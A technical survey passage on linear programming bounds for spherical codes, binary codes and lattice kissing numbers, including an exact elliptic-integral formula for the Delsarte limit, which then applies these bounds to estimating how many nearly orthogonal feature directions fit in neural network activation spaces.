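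The proof uses the simpler problem of finding how small r can be when a function g, not identically zero, has g(0) = 0 and Fourier transform −g, and is non-negative for |x| ≥ r. The integral of g is the value of its Fourier transform at 0, which is −g(0) = 0. The negative values of g therefore account for half of the integral of |g|, and they all lie within distance r of the origin. OpenAI proved that for every c < 1/π, the ball of radius c√n contains only an exponentially small fraction of the integral of |g|. Hence r cannot be smaller than (1/π − o(1))√n.

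The proof rescales g so that the integral of |g| is 1 and treats it as a function of the logarithm of the distance from the origin. The Fourier transform in this variable extends to complex frequencies in a strip. On one edge of the strip, this transform has absolute value at most 1. On the other edge, its values are related to those on the first by a ratio of gamma functions, because the ordinary Fourier transform of g is −g. The maximum principle for analytic functions then bounds the logarithm of its absolute value inside the strip by a weighted average of the bounds on the two edges. Close to the first edge, this average is a positive multiple of n ln(π²c²), up to smaller terms, which is negative exactly when c < 1/π, and the exponential decay follows.

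An earlier, cruder approach compared the integral of |g| with the integral of g² and gave only √(e/8) in place of √(e/2π). This is the same floor of 2^(−0.7787n) that Torquato and Stillinger found in 2006. According to OpenAI, such an estimate falls short because it ignores where the negative values lie.

Showing that 1/π is attainable required finding functions for all large n. The construction starts from the Gaussian e^(−π|x|²), which equals its own Fourier transform. Multiplying the Gaussian's transform in the logarithmic variable by an even function preserves this symmetry. Without that factor, the method would produce functions whose last sign change is near √n/√(2π). The right factor multiplies this radius by √(2/π), reducing it to √n/π. This factor would also destroy the rapid decay the functions need, so OpenAI weakened it slightly and added a much smaller correction to control the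 functions far from the origin.

The density bound is the volume of a ball of radius r/2. The n-th root of the volume of the unit ball is about √(2πe/n), and multiplying this by √n/(2π) gives √(e/2π).

The hierarchy for spherical codes gives the same packing bound by a separate route. Each level, combined with the conversion from codes to packings, gives an exponent strictly below 0.6044, and these exponents approach 0.6044 as the level increases. To prove this, OpenAI took the numbers x_i and y_j from the zeros and turning points of Chebyshev polynomials, which alternate as the hierarchy requires.

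Because the packing rate has been proved, the floor of 0.2742 for Delsarte's method at s = 1/2 no longer depends on a conjecture. The level-2 exponent of 0.2749 is only 0.0007 above this floor.

### The quantum proof for binary codes

At the same time, Omar Alrabiah and Venkatesan Guruswami proved new bounds for binary codes by a method that looks entirely different. Their paper, *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* (2026), treats a code as a set of messages sent through a noisy quantum channel. Barg showed that their basic bound is identical to OpenAI's and explained why.

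Write h(u) = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u), and let δ be the relative distance of the code. OpenAI's bound for binary codes has the same structure as the two-parameter family on the sphere. The exponent is at most h(a) − h(b) whenever 0 ≤ b < a ≤ 1/2 and

2(a − b)(1 − a − b)/√(a(1 − a)) > 1 − 2δ.

The quantum proof replaces each bit of a codeword with a qubit, whose state is a unit vector in two dimensions. A 0 becomes (√(1 − p), √p) and a 1 becomes (√p, √(1 − p)), for some p between 0 and 1/2. At this stage, a codeword of n bits corresponds to a unit vector in 2ⁿ dimensions, and so to the line that vector spans. Two codewords that differ in m positions have vectors with inner product (2√(p(1 − p)))^m.

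Next, the channel flips each bit with probability η and discards the record of which bits it flipped. Each codeword now corresponds to a random mixture of states instead of a single state. When n is large, almost all of this mixture lies in a subspace of dimension about e^(h(b)n), where b depends on p and η. The average over all possible strings lies almost entirely in a larger subspace of dimension about e^(h(a)n), with a = ½ − √(p(1 − p)). This larger subspace does not depend on η or on the codeword. The exponent h(a) − h(b) again comes from dividing the dimension of the larger subspace, which all codewords share, by the dimension of the smaller one, which changes with the codeword.

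A standard quantum measurement recovers each bit with error probability ½[1 − (1 − 2p)(1 − 2η)²]. Alrabiah and Guruswami proved that the bound h(a) − h(b) holds for any code of relative distance δ as long as this probability is below δ. More noise lowers the bound but raises the error probability, so the best η makes the error probability equal to δ. Barg substituted this η and found that the resulting a and b satisfy OpenAI's condition with equality. The two proofs therefore minimise the same expression along the same curve.

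The endpoints of this curve give two older bounds. The endpoint with no noise (b = 0) gives the first bound of McEliece and colleagues, and the one with p = 0 and a = 1/2 gives Elias's bound. At δ = 1/4, the best point between them lowers the exponent from 0.2458 to 0.2429.

This basic bound does not beat the 1977 results at every distance. At δ = 0.1 it gives 0.485, while the second bound of McEliece and colleagues, which uses codewords that all have the same number of ones, gives about 0.480. So both teams improved the second bound too. OpenAI attached separate harmonics to the positions of a codeword's ones and the positions of its zeros. Alrabiah and Guruswami used a channel that hides a random bit and reveals whether it matches the input.

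OpenAI's inequality holds for every finite n, while the quantum argument relies on typical behavior at large n. Barg notes that a better channel would not immediately yield a better test polynomial, because the quantum argument does not establish the signs that such a polynomial needs.

Barg also suggested where a further improvement might come from. Multiplying by the inner product t gives a second matrix on the same subspaces, with the entries from the model's false start. Its largest eigenvalue tends to 2√((a − b)(1 − a − b)), which is larger than the Λ in the valid proof when b > 0. A proof that used an eigenvalue closer to this one would allow a smaller a and therefore a lower exponent.

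## The exact limit of linear programming, October 2026

If the larger eigenvalue that Barg pointed to could be used in full, the exponent for binary codes at δ = 1/4 would fall from 0.2429 to 0.1308. This is the Gilbert–Varshamov rate, so the upper and lower bounds would meet. On 13 October 2026 Salmon showed that no proof based on test polynomials can bring the exponent at this distance below 0.2423. Salmon's paper also gives the exact exponent of the Delsarte bound on the sphere for every threshold s between 0 and 1.

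### The formula and its values

The formula uses the complete elliptic integrals, which also give the period of a pendulum and the perimeter of an ellipse. For a number κ between 0 and 1, they are

K = ∫₀^(π/2) dt/√(1 − κ² sin² t) and E = ∫₀^(π/2) √(1 − κ² sin² t) dt.

Let K′ and E′ be the same two integrals with √(1 − κ²) in place of κ. Each κ belongs to one threshold,

s = (K − E)/(κK),

and the exponent of the Delsarte bound at this threshold is

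½ + ½ ln(K/π) + ¼ ln κ + K((1 + κ²)K′ − 2E′)/(2π).

As κ increases from 0 to 1, s also increases from 0 to 1, so each threshold s corresponds to exactly one κ. For the kissing number, κ is about 0.8592. The four integrals are then K = 2.136, E = 1.218, K′ = 1.692 and E′ = 1.462, and the exponent is 0.2749.

The table compares this limit with the other exponents, using Salmon's values. The 1978 column includes the cap step.

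| Threshold s | Greedy | Samorodnitsky's floor | Exact limit | 1978 bound | Exact ÷ greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.005025 | 0.011310 | 0.017589 | 0.017595 | 3.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.032269 | 0.058103 | 0.083708 | 0.083936 | 2.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.143841 | 0.211040 | 0.274903 | 0.277913 | 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.413339 | 0.524164 | 0.620782 | 0.624487 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.830366 | 0.966964 | 1.078928 | 1.082632 | 1.30 |
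| 0.95 | 1.163951 | 1.309004 | 1.425501 | 1.429206 | 1.22 |

The 1978 bound is very close to the best that linear programming can do. At s = 0.5, the exact limit is only 1.1% below the 1978 exponent. Test polynomials can cover only 4.5% of the distance from that exponent down to Samorodnitsky's floor, which had left room for a much larger improvement. At s = 0.1, the limit is just 0.03% below the 1978 exponent, a difference that lowers the upper bound by only 6% even in 10,000 dimensions.

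For thresholds s from 0.75 upwards, the improvement is about 0.0037 nats, the same as for sphere packings when that improvement is converted to nats. As s approaches 1, the exact exponent approaches ½ ln(e/(π(1 − s))), the lower limit that follows from the Cohn–Elkies program by Cohn and Zhao's comparison. The exponent and this limit already agree to six decimal places at s = 0.75.

OpenAI's hierarchy had achieved most of the possible improvement by August. Its first level, with all three parameters free, gives 0.27492 at s = 0.5, compared with the limit of 0.27490.

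The gap to the greedy bound remains large. The relative gap is still widest near orthogonality, but the absolute gap grows with s, from 0.013 at s = 0.1 to 0.262 at s = 0.95.

### Why no test polynomial does better

Let f be a test polynomial with f₀ = 1, and let M be the average of |f(t)| when t is the inner product of two random points. Since f averages 1, its positive values contribute (M + 1)/2 to M, which is more than half, and f is positive only for t > s. Salmon shows that if f(1) is too small, the values of |f| on t > s contribute too little to M for this to hold. OpenAI's proof of the packing rate follows a similar plan, using the negative values of a function near the origin.

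The main tool is the transform

f̂(λ) = ∫ f(t) e^(nλt) w(t) dt

for complex numbers λ = σ + iη. Let v(λ) = (1/n) ln(|f̂(λ)|/M). Two simple estimates limit v from above:

- v(λ) ≤ |σ|, because t lies between −1 and 1.
- v(λ) ≤ R + Θ(λ), where R = (1/n) ln(f(1)/M) and Θ(λ) is the exponent of the largest transform of any single P_k at λ. This holds because the coefficients of f are non-negative and add up to f(1).

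Since M is at least 1, R is at most the exponent of the bound obtained from f, so it is enough to bound R from below.

The lower of the two estimates forms a ceiling over the complex plane, and v has to stay below it. The ceiling alone gives only the greedy exponent. We can improve on this because v is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of any circle is at most its average over the circle, as is true of the logarithm of the absolute value of any analytic function. So v lies below V, the largest subharmonic function that fits under the ceiling. Finding V is called an obstacle problem. On a line instead of a plane, the subharmonic functions are the convex ones, and V would look like a string pulled tight underneath the ceiling.

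Now multiply |f(t)|w(t) by e^(nσt) for some σ > 0. This increases the part above s by a factor of at least e^(nσs). The total after multiplication is at most about M e^(nV(σ)), by Plancherel's theorem, which relates the integral of the square of a function to that of its Fourier transform. The part of |f| above s is therefore at most

M e^(n(V(σ) − sσ)),

up to slower factors. If V(σ) is less than sσ for some σ, this is exponentially smaller than M, which contradicts the fact that it is more than M/2. Raising R raises the ceiling and with it V. The critical R is the one at which the slope of V at σ = 0, along the real axis, equals s.

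Salmon found V explicitly. It touches the ceiling only on the imaginary axis, where σ = 0. There, V equals the first estimate, which is zero, when |η| ≤ κK/π, and the second estimate when |η| ≥ K/π. In the gaps between these values, V does not touch the ceiling. The parameter κ is the ratio of a gap's lower end to its upper end, measured in |η|. At s = 0.5, these ends are 0.584 and 0.680. Elliptic integrals appear because the slope of V involves √((λ² + a²)(λ² + b²)), where a and b are the ends of the gap.

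A small change extends this argument to nearly orthogonal vectors. For coherence ε, a test polynomial f has to be non-positive only between −ε and ε. Averaging f(t) and f(−t) makes it even without weakening the bound. Half of its positive part then lies above ε, so the part of |f| above ε is more than M/4 instead of M/2. This difference does not affect the exponent, so the extra freedom of the two-sided condition gives no better exponent at any fixed coherence.

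### How the hierarchy reaches the limit

For the other half of the proof, Salmon optimised over all levels of OpenAI's hierarchy at once. Level r has r + 1 numbers x_i, r numbers y_j that lie between them, and positive weights R_i that add up to 1.

Alternating numbers like these also arise from matrices. Restricting a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues x_i to the vectors perpendicular to a unit vector γ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues lie between the x_i. A suitable γ makes these eigenvalues equal to the y_j, and the weight R_i is then the square of γ's component along the eigenvector for x_i.

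Placing weight R_i at each point x_i gives a probability measure. This measure also determines the y_j, because they are the zeros of the function Σ R_i/(z − x_i). A choice of level and parameters is therefore the same as a choice of a probability measure concentrated on finitely many points. The condition on Λ becomes

average of √(4x/(1 + 4x)) > s,

which is linear in the measure, and the exponent is a convex function of the measure. In a convex problem, every local minimum is a global one. Finite measures can approximate all others, so the minimum can be taken over every probability measure on the non-negative numbers.

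The best measure has infinitely many points,

x_j = 1/(4 sinh² ξ_j), with ξ_j = (j + ½)πK′/K for j = 0, 1, 2, …,

and weights proportional to cosh ξ_j/sinh² ξ_j. Its exponent is exactly the value from the obstacle problem, which completes the proof.

The earlier bounds came so close because the best measure has almost all its weight at its first one or two points. The direct 1978 bound corresponds to a measure with one point, and the first level of OpenAI's hierarchy corresponds to a measure with two. At s = 0.5, the best measure has 93.4% of its weight at the first point and 6.0% at the second. At s = 0.1, it has 99.7% at the first point.

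### The steps from binary codes

Salmon first used both ideas on binary codes. In August, William Gay, Fernando Granha Jeronimo and Lenny Liu had developed a binary counterpart of OpenAI's full hierarchy in *The honeycomb framework for code bounds*. A month later, *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is ½ − 1/π* determined the limit of Delsarte's method at a single distance, δ = ½ − 1/π (about 0.182), where the exponent is exactly ½ ln 2, half the largest possible value.

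| Bound at δ = ½ − 1/π | Exponent |
|---|---|
| McEliece and colleagues, second bound | 0.34781 |
| OpenAI | 0.34696 |
| Gay, Jeronimo and Liu, first level | 0.34681 |
| Exact limit | 0.34657 |

Half rate is special because a linear code can then be its own dual, meaning it consists of exactly the strings that share an even number of ones with every codeword. This symmetry reduces the problem to functions that a Fourier-type transform leaves unchanged or multiplies by −1, much as in the simpler problem for sphere packings. Salmon had to solve only one boundary-value problem on a half-disk to show that nothing lower is possible, but needed arbitrarily deep levels of the honeycomb hierarchy to reach the value.

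In the October theorem, the other distances come in pairs, one on each side of ½ − 1/π, and the two exponents in each pair add up to ln 2. Salmon already had candidate upper bounds with this property. To prove them exact, it was enough to show that the true exponents in each pair add up to at least ln 2.

Language models contributed to both halves of the proof. Salmon formulated the upper bounds with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5, with light direction, recast the half-rate proof as an obstacle problem that works at every distance.

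### The logarithm near orthogonality

Expanding the formula for small κ shows what happens near orthogonality. The threshold s is then about κ/2 and K′ is about ln(4/κ). The constant terms cancel, as do the terms in ln κ that have no factor of κ², which leaves

(κ²/8)(ln(4/κ) + ½).

Substituting κ = 2s gives

(s²/4) ln(4e/s²),

the same leading form as for the 1978 bound. The ratio of the upper exponent to the greedy one is therefore still about ½ + ln(2/s), which is 5.8 at s = 0.01. Better test polynomials cannot remove this logarithm, or even improve the constant in front of it.

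A simpler argument for nearly orthogonal vectors leaves a logarithm too. It uses the trace inequality, for whose other applications Balla refers to Noga Alon's *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* (2009). Take N vectors with coherence at most ε, and raise every entry of their Gram matrix to the power k. The diagonal entries are still 1, and the others are now at most ε^k in absolute value. The rank is at most D, the binomial coefficient "n + k − 1 choose k", because ⟨x, y⟩^k is a sum of products of degree-k monomials in the coordinates of x and of y. The trace inequality gives

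N² ≤ D(N + N²ε^(2k)),

so N ≤ 2D as long as Dε^(2k) ≤ ½.

For small ε, the smallest k that meets this condition is about eε²n. The resulting exponent is about

eε² ln(1/ε²).

The rank argument's exponent differs from the linear programming exponent mainly in the constant, which is e instead of 1/4. At ε = 0.1 the rank argument gives 0.127, about seven times the Delsarte limit.

The rank argument is a weaker form of Delsarte's. The polynomial t^(2k) − ε^(2k) is non-positive between −ε and ε, and its Gegenbauer coefficients for degrees above zero are non-negative. Its constant coefficient is the average of t^(2k) over random pairs, minus ε^(2k). That average is at least 1/D, so Delsarte's theorem always gives a bound at least as good as the rank argument's.

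### What could still close the gap

The true exponent could lie anywhere from the greedy value to the Delsarte limit, and nobody has found codes that raise the lower end. When the coherence shrinks as n grows, there are sets much larger than the greedy estimate suggests. The line sets connected with Kerdock codes have n(n + 2)/2 vectors at ε = 1/√n, so ln N is about 2 ln n, while nε²/2 is only ½. A logarithmic factor over the greedy estimate can therefore occur in that range, but this does not settle the exponent at a fixed coherence.

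To lower the upper end, a proof has to use more than Delsarte's inequalities. By duality, there are lists of pair counts that satisfy all these inequalities and whose totals grow at the exact rate in the table. A proof of a better bound would have to show that no codes have such counts. Constraints on three or four points can rule out such counts in particular dimensions, but they have not yet led to a better exponent. In late October, Bockhaus and Glazyrin still credited the best asymptotic upper bounds on kissing numbers to Delsarte's method.

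Two techniques that helped earlier do not improve on the exact limit. Restricting the code to a cap lowered the 1978 exponent at large thresholds, but it does not lower the exact values in the table. Barg had asked how low the quantum method's bounds for binary codes could go if the channel's output could have any number of dimensions. According to Salmon, they approach the exact Delsarte rate, which is the limit of linear programming, but never go below it.

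### Lattice kissing numbers

For lattices, there is already an upper bound below the Delsarte limit. It comes from considering a whole packing instead of only the balls around one ball. Let d be the diameter of the balls, and let f be a function of distance with a non-negative Fourier transform, f(d) < 0, and f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ d. For any N ball centres, the sum of f(x − y) over all ordered pairs is at least zero. Each centre paired with itself contributes f(0), each touching pair contributes f(d), and no other pair contributes a positive amount. The average number of balls touching a ball is therefore at most

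f(0)/|f(d)|.

In a lattice packing every ball touches the same number of others, so this also bounds the lattice's kissing number.

In *A Fourier consequence for lattice kissing numbers and average contacts*, dated 2 October 2026, Scott Duke Kominers used the functions from OpenAI's packing proof to obtain an exponent of ½ ln(2e/π), or 0.27421. As Salmon points out, this is strictly below the Delsarte value of 0.27490. In 1,000 dimensions, the bounds given by the two exponents differ by a factor of two.

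The result covers lattices and the average number of contacts in any finite packing of equal balls. It does not bound the kissing number itself, because a single ball could touch exponentially many others that touch almost nothing else, and the average would stay small. Bockhaus and Glazyrin note that all upper bounds so far for packings with balls of different sizes, including their own, effectively use only the balls around one ball. They consider it an interesting problem to find arguments that use the whole packing.

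The kissing numbers of known lattices are much further from this upper bound than the greedy bound is from the Delsarte limit. Until this autumn, those of the best known lattice families grew only like e^(c(ln n)²) for some constant c. Laarhoven and Kominers (2026), in *A lattice family with kissing numbers τ(Lₙ) ≥ e^(2√n)*, raised the growth to about e^(2√n), building on initial constructions that each author had developed with GPT-6 Astra.

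The construction labels the *n* coordinates by the elements of a finite field with *n* elements. The goal is a lattice whose shortest vectors have *a* coordinates equal to 1, *a* equal to −1, and the rest 0. Each vector of this form gives two polynomials of degree *a*, one whose roots are the labels of the 1s and one whose roots are the labels of the −1s. The lattice contains the vectors for which the difference of these polynomials is a multiple of a fixed polynomial *q* of degree *a* − 1.

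No shorter vector can satisfy the lattice's conditions. If a vector's positive coordinates sum to m, its two polynomials have degree m and the same leading term, so their difference has degree at most m − 1. A non-zero multiple of q has degree at least a − 1, so m ≥ a. There are about n^(2a)/(a!)² candidate vectors and n^(a−1) possible choices of q, so for some q, at least about n^(a+1)/(a!)² of them remain. This number is largest when a is close to √n, where it grows like e^(2√n).

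In 1,000 dimensions, e^(2√n) is about 10^27, while Kominers's upper exponent corresponds to about 10^119. Since e^(2√n) grows more slowly than any exponential, the best proven lower exponent for lattices is still zero. In 2019 Serge Vlăduţ claimed to have constructed lattices with exponentially large kissing numbers, but other researchers later found the constructions invalid. It is not known whether such lattices exist.

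## What the bounds say about features in neural networks

Interpretability papers often cite the exponential growth of nearly orthogonal sets to explain how a network could store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that n dimensions have room for exp(n) almost orthogonal vectors, with cosines below some ε. For a fixed ε the growth is exponential, but much slower than eⁿ. At ε = 0.1 the rate is between 0.0050 and 0.0176 nats per dimension. At the width of a real network, subexponential factors also affect how many vectors fit.

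A packing bound assumes that every feature is a single unit vector and that no two features overlap by more than ε, even if they never occur together. It also gives a rare, unimportant feature as much room as a common one. If even one pair overlaps by more than ε, the bound no longer applies to the whole set.

### Computing a ceiling

Choose the width n and the largest overlap ε to allow, in absolute value. Every valid upper bound on the number N of directions is a ceiling, so the smallest one counts:

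- For ε up to 1/√(n + 2), which is just below 1/√n, use N ≤ n(1 − ε²)/(1 − nε²).
- Just above that, use the degree-four bound, N ≤ n(n + 2)(1 − ε²)/(3 − (n + 2)ε²). It grows without limit as ε approaches √(3/(n + 2)).
- For larger ε, use half of the Levenshtein bound at threshold ε.

Halving the Levenshtein bound does not make full use of the two-sided condition, but test polynomials in t² do. Let Q_i be the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree i for n + 2 dimensions, let q_i be its value at ε, and let D_i be the binomial coefficient "n + i − 1 choose i". Take the smallest j ≥ 0 for which q_{j+2} is zero or negative. Then

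N ≤ (q_j − q_{j+2})/(q_j/D_{j+2} − q_{j+2}/D_j).

The test polynomial is the square of q_j Q_{j+2}(t) − q_{j+2} Q_j(t), divided by t² − ε². Its coefficients are non-negative for the same reasons as those of the 1978 polynomial. With j = 0 and j = 1 the formula reduces to the two simpler bounds above, and in eight dimensions at ε = 1/2 it gives the exact value, 120.

The greedy bound, halved for the two-sided condition, is the simplest way to get a number of features that certainly fits. At the widths of real models, explicit constructions often give a far larger number.

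### One hundred dimensions

Intuition can stray far from these limits, as a popular demonstration shows. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, the text version of a 3Blue1Brown video, describe how Sanderson's program nudged 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions towards being perpendicular. The final plot seemed to show every angle between 89 and 91 degrees.

The cosine of 89 degrees is 0.01745. For that value the first formula gives 103.1, so at most 103 vectors can meet this condition in 100 dimensions. The 101 corners of a regular simplex meet it, so the maximum is 101, 102 or 103.

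The text now includes a correction, because Sanderson found a mistake in the code. The program barely penalised pairs that pointed in almost the same or opposite directions, and some pairs had drifted to those positions, at the far edges of the plot. The trace inequality gives a lower bound on the number of pairs outside the range of 89 to 91 degrees. For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the squared overlap averages at least 0.0099 over all pairs. Pairs within the range contribute at most 0.0003 each, and no pair can contribute more than 1, so at least 0.96% of the pairs, about 480,000 out of 50 million, lie outside it. Putting 100 copies of a vector on each of the 100 coordinate axes comes close to this minimum, since 99% of the pairs are then exactly perpendicular and the rest are parallel.

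The claim also fails for the best possible arrangement of vectors. The degree-four bound, solved for ε, shows that any 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.140, so some pair is at least 8 degrees away from perpendicular.

The correction also quotes a viewer, Nick Yoder, who estimates that the range from 89 to 91 degrees only becomes interesting above 250,000 dimensions. This is too pessimistic, because the Kerdock-type set in 4,096 dimensions already has 8,392,704 vectors with every pairwise angle between 89.1 and 90.9 degrees. Yoder also estimates that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions hold well over 40 billion vectors at 85 degrees. This is correct, since the greedy bound guarantees about 2.7 × 10^21.

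### 768 dimensions

At n = 768 and ε = 0.1, the greedy bound guarantees only 181 directions under the two-sided condition. Luisto looked for larger sets by computer, using random vectors, random projections of higher-dimensional bases, and a method that treats each vector and its negative as repelling charges. The best set of 8,000 vectors had a coherence of 0.0823. Luisto suggested that if different methods gave similar results, this might be weak evidence that a mathematical limit was near.

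Luisto's set is well below the limit. A larger set comes from splitting the 768 coordinates into three blocks of 256 and placing a Kerdock-type set in each. Each Kerdock-type set has 33,024 vectors with coherence 1/16 (0.0625), and vectors from different blocks are orthogonal. Together the three blocks hold 99,072 vectors with the same coherence, twelve times as many as Luisto's set and with smaller overlaps. A general-purpose search has little chance of finding such a regular arrangement.

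Half of the Levenshtein bound gives an upper bound of 5.5 × 10^11, and the formula with polynomials in t² lowers this to 1.1 × 10^11. So the largest set at ε = 0.1 has between about 10^5 and 10^11 members.

### 4,096 dimensions

Several language models, including the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-1 and Mistral, have 4,096-dimensional hidden states. Multiplying the exponents at ε = 0.1 by 4,096 suggests a maximum of between 10^9 and 10^31 feature directions, though neither figure is reliable.

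The recurrence for the Gegenbauer polynomials gives P₁₅(0.1) > 0 and P₁₆(0.1) < 0, so the degree-31 piece of the Levenshtein bound applies. Half of its value is 4.6 × 10^42, and the two-sided formula gives 1.8 × 10^42. Both are about 10^11 times the figure from the exponent. The asymptotic formula assumes that the largest zero of P_k has reached its limiting position, in which case k of about 10 would be enough. In 4,096 dimensions the zero has not reached that position, and k has to be about 15. Each extra degree multiplies the bound by roughly 300.

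This means only that we cannot use e^(0.0176n) as an upper bound at this width. It does not prove that 10^42 directions fit, or even that 10^31 do. At a smaller threshold, such a bound can be false. At ε = 1/64, the upper exponent would give about 15 vectors, but the Kerdock-type set has over eight million. OpenAI's new polynomials should not improve the bound at ε = 0.1 in so few dimensions.

The lower figure of 10^9 is also too small. The greedy bound gives 7 × 10^9 once we include the slower factors, and an algebraic construction gives much more. It labels the coordinates with the 4,096 elements x of a finite field. Each polynomial f(x) = ax + bx³ + cx⁵ + dx⁷ with coefficients in the field defines a vector whose coordinate at x is 1/64 or −1/64. The sign is determined by applying the trace, a linear map from the field to {0, 1}, to f(x). A theorem of André Weil on sums over finite fields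 implies that any two different vectors have an inner product of at most 6/64, or 0.094. Each of the four coefficients can take 4,096 values, so there are 4,096⁴, or 2.8 × 10^14, such vectors.

| n and ε | Greedy bound | Explicit set | Ceiling | Upper exponent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, cos 89° | 2 | 101 | 103 | 1 |
| 768, 0.1 | 181 | 99,072 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^5 |
| 4,096, 1/64 | 4 | 8,392,704 | 8,392,704 | 15 |
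| 4,096, 0.1 | 7 × 10^9 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^42 | 2 × 10^31 |

### Dictionaries of learned features

Researchers usually look for feature directions with a sparse autoencoder. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector by combining a few directions from a fixed list. This list is called the dictionary.

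The Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, are a typical published example. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses one dictionary of 16,384 directions for each of 26 layers, 425,984 directions in total. Each layer has its own activation space, so a packing bound applies to each dictionary separately. Solving the first formula for ε shows that 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions must have a coherence of at least 0.019. A Kerdock-type set that uses only 1,024 of the coordinates has 525,312 vectors with a coherence of 0.031. The directions in each dictionary could therefore be very close to orthogonal to one another.

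Anthropic trained a much larger dictionary, with about 34 million directions, on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The model's width is not public, but in 4,096 dimensions a set of this size would have a coherence of at least 0.025, and the finite-field construction with polynomials up to degree five would give 0.0625. The difference between thousands and millions of features is negligible compared with the upper bound of 10^42 at ε = 0.1.

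The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the size of a dictionary is a choice researchers make before training, not a count of the features in the model. Elhage and colleagues expected this choice to be difficult, and thought a full dictionary for a large model might need a thousand or more times as many directions as the model has neurons. For 4,096 neurons, even a thousand times as many would be only about four million directions.

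### Measured overlaps

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature and took its direction from the matrix the model uses to predict the next token. The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/n.

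Random unit vectors have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/n, and the trace inequality shows that no set with many more than n vectors can have a noticeably lower mean. The scaling is what we would expect if models spread their token vectors about as evenly as random ones. But it cannot show how close the models are to a packing limit, which concerns the largest overlap. A set can have an average near the minimum and still contain nearly parallel pairs, as Sanderson's 10,000 vectors did.

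Luisto measured input vectors and found much larger overlaps. The mean cosine between two token vectors is 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT. For GPT-2 this implies a mean squared overlap of 0.076, nearly 60 times 1/768. This is hard to reconcile with a simple 1/n law, because GPT-2 uses the same token vectors for input and for prediction. Most of the overlap seems to come from a component that all the vectors share, since the cosines vary little around their mean. The two results would agree better if Liu and colleagues had removed that component first.

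Either way, tokens may not represent features well. Luisto points out that a token's vector could be a mixture of several feature directions, in which case the vectors of two related words should overlap even if the features are nearly orthogonal.

Small trained networks give more direct evidence, because the experimenter knows the features. Liu and colleagues trained networks to compress up to 10,240 features into a much smaller number of dimensions, n. The number of features that a network represented strongly, with vectors longer than 1, grew roughly like n²/2 until the network ran out of features. The mean squared overlap of these vectors was close to the minimum that the trace inequality allows. The growth matches the upper bound of n(n + 1)/2 on the size of a set of equiangular lines. There was no particular reason to expect exponential growth, even though exponentially many directions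 would fit at any fixed ε, because training minimised the total error instead of filling the space up to some chosen overlap.

### When the ceiling matters

The upper bound is a serious restriction when n or ε is small. Each attention head in the smallest GPT-2 compares tokens in a 64-dimensional space. At ε = 0.1, at most 176 directions fit in that space, fewer than three per dimension. At ε = 0.2, the bound rises to 11,264.

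Even in 4,096 dimensions, at most 6,936 directions fit at ε = 0.01, but raising ε to 1/64 allows over a thousand times as many. An argument that a model has room for millions of features therefore depends heavily on how much overlap its later layers can tolerate.

One reason to want a strict cap is to get a guarantee that holds for every combination of features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues studied a simple readout in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), for features that are either present with strength 1 or absent. The readout takes the inner product of the activation vector with each feature's direction, subtracts a fixed amount, and sets negative results to zero. It succeeds if the features that are present, and no others, give positive results.

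They found an exact condition for success with every combination of up to k features. For unit vectors, the sum of each direction's k largest positive overlaps and the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative overlaps must be less than 1. Positive overlaps can make an absent feature look present, and negative overlaps can hide a present one. If all overlaps are at most ε in absolute value, (2k − 1)ε < 1 is sufficient.

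At ε = 0.1 this guarantees success for only five features at once, whatever the width of the model. The limit is exact for equiangular sets with more than n + 1 vectors, so with the 276 lines in 23 dimensions, where ε = 1/5, success is guaranteed for any two features but fails for some sets of three. A uniform cap guarantees success for 50 features at once only if ε is below 1/99, which limits a 4,096-dimensional space to about 7,000 features.

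### Interference from many active features

Networks may not need a guarantee for every combination of features. If the k active features are a random selection, their overlaps with a given direction partly cancel, and the total is typically about √(k/n). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this estimate for random directions.

A rough calculation shows what this allows. Suppose a readout decides whether each of N features is present by checking if its inner product exceeds 1/2. It makes a mistake when the interference reaches 1/2. Among N readings, the largest interference is about √(2 ln N) times the typical size, so avoiding all mistakes requires

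k < n/(8 ln N).

In 4,096 dimensions, this permits about 31 active features with 10 million random directions and 22 with 10 billion. The limit falls slowly as the dictionary grows, but each additional active feature uses up a sizeable part of it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a result of the same form. If the directions have low coherence and cover the space evenly, their readout succeeds with high probability for up to about n/ln N randomly chosen features, ignoring a constant factor. In the worst case, the limit for their sets of directions is of order √n or somewhat lower.

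The constant depends on what the network has to compute. Li and colleagues calculated it for a layer that must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present. When ln k is small compared with ln N, a layer with a fixed threshold halfway between the two cases needs about 8k ln N dimensions for all its outputs to be correct with high probability. Choosing the best threshold reduces this to 2k ln N. Requiring the expected number of errors to tend to zero doubles both figures, because many pairs share a feature and one bad reading of it can make the outputs for all of them wrong.

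This limit on k becomes a limit on N if each feature has a fixed chance p of being present. The number of active features is then about pN, and the rough condition becomes

N ln N < n/(8p).

For p = 1/1,000 and n = 4,096, the largest N is about 47,500, or 12 features per dimension. For p = 1/1,000,000, it is about 30 million. Both numbers are well below the 2.8 × 10^14 directions that certainly fit at ε = 0.1, so interference from many active features becomes a problem long before the space runs out of nearly orthogonal directions.

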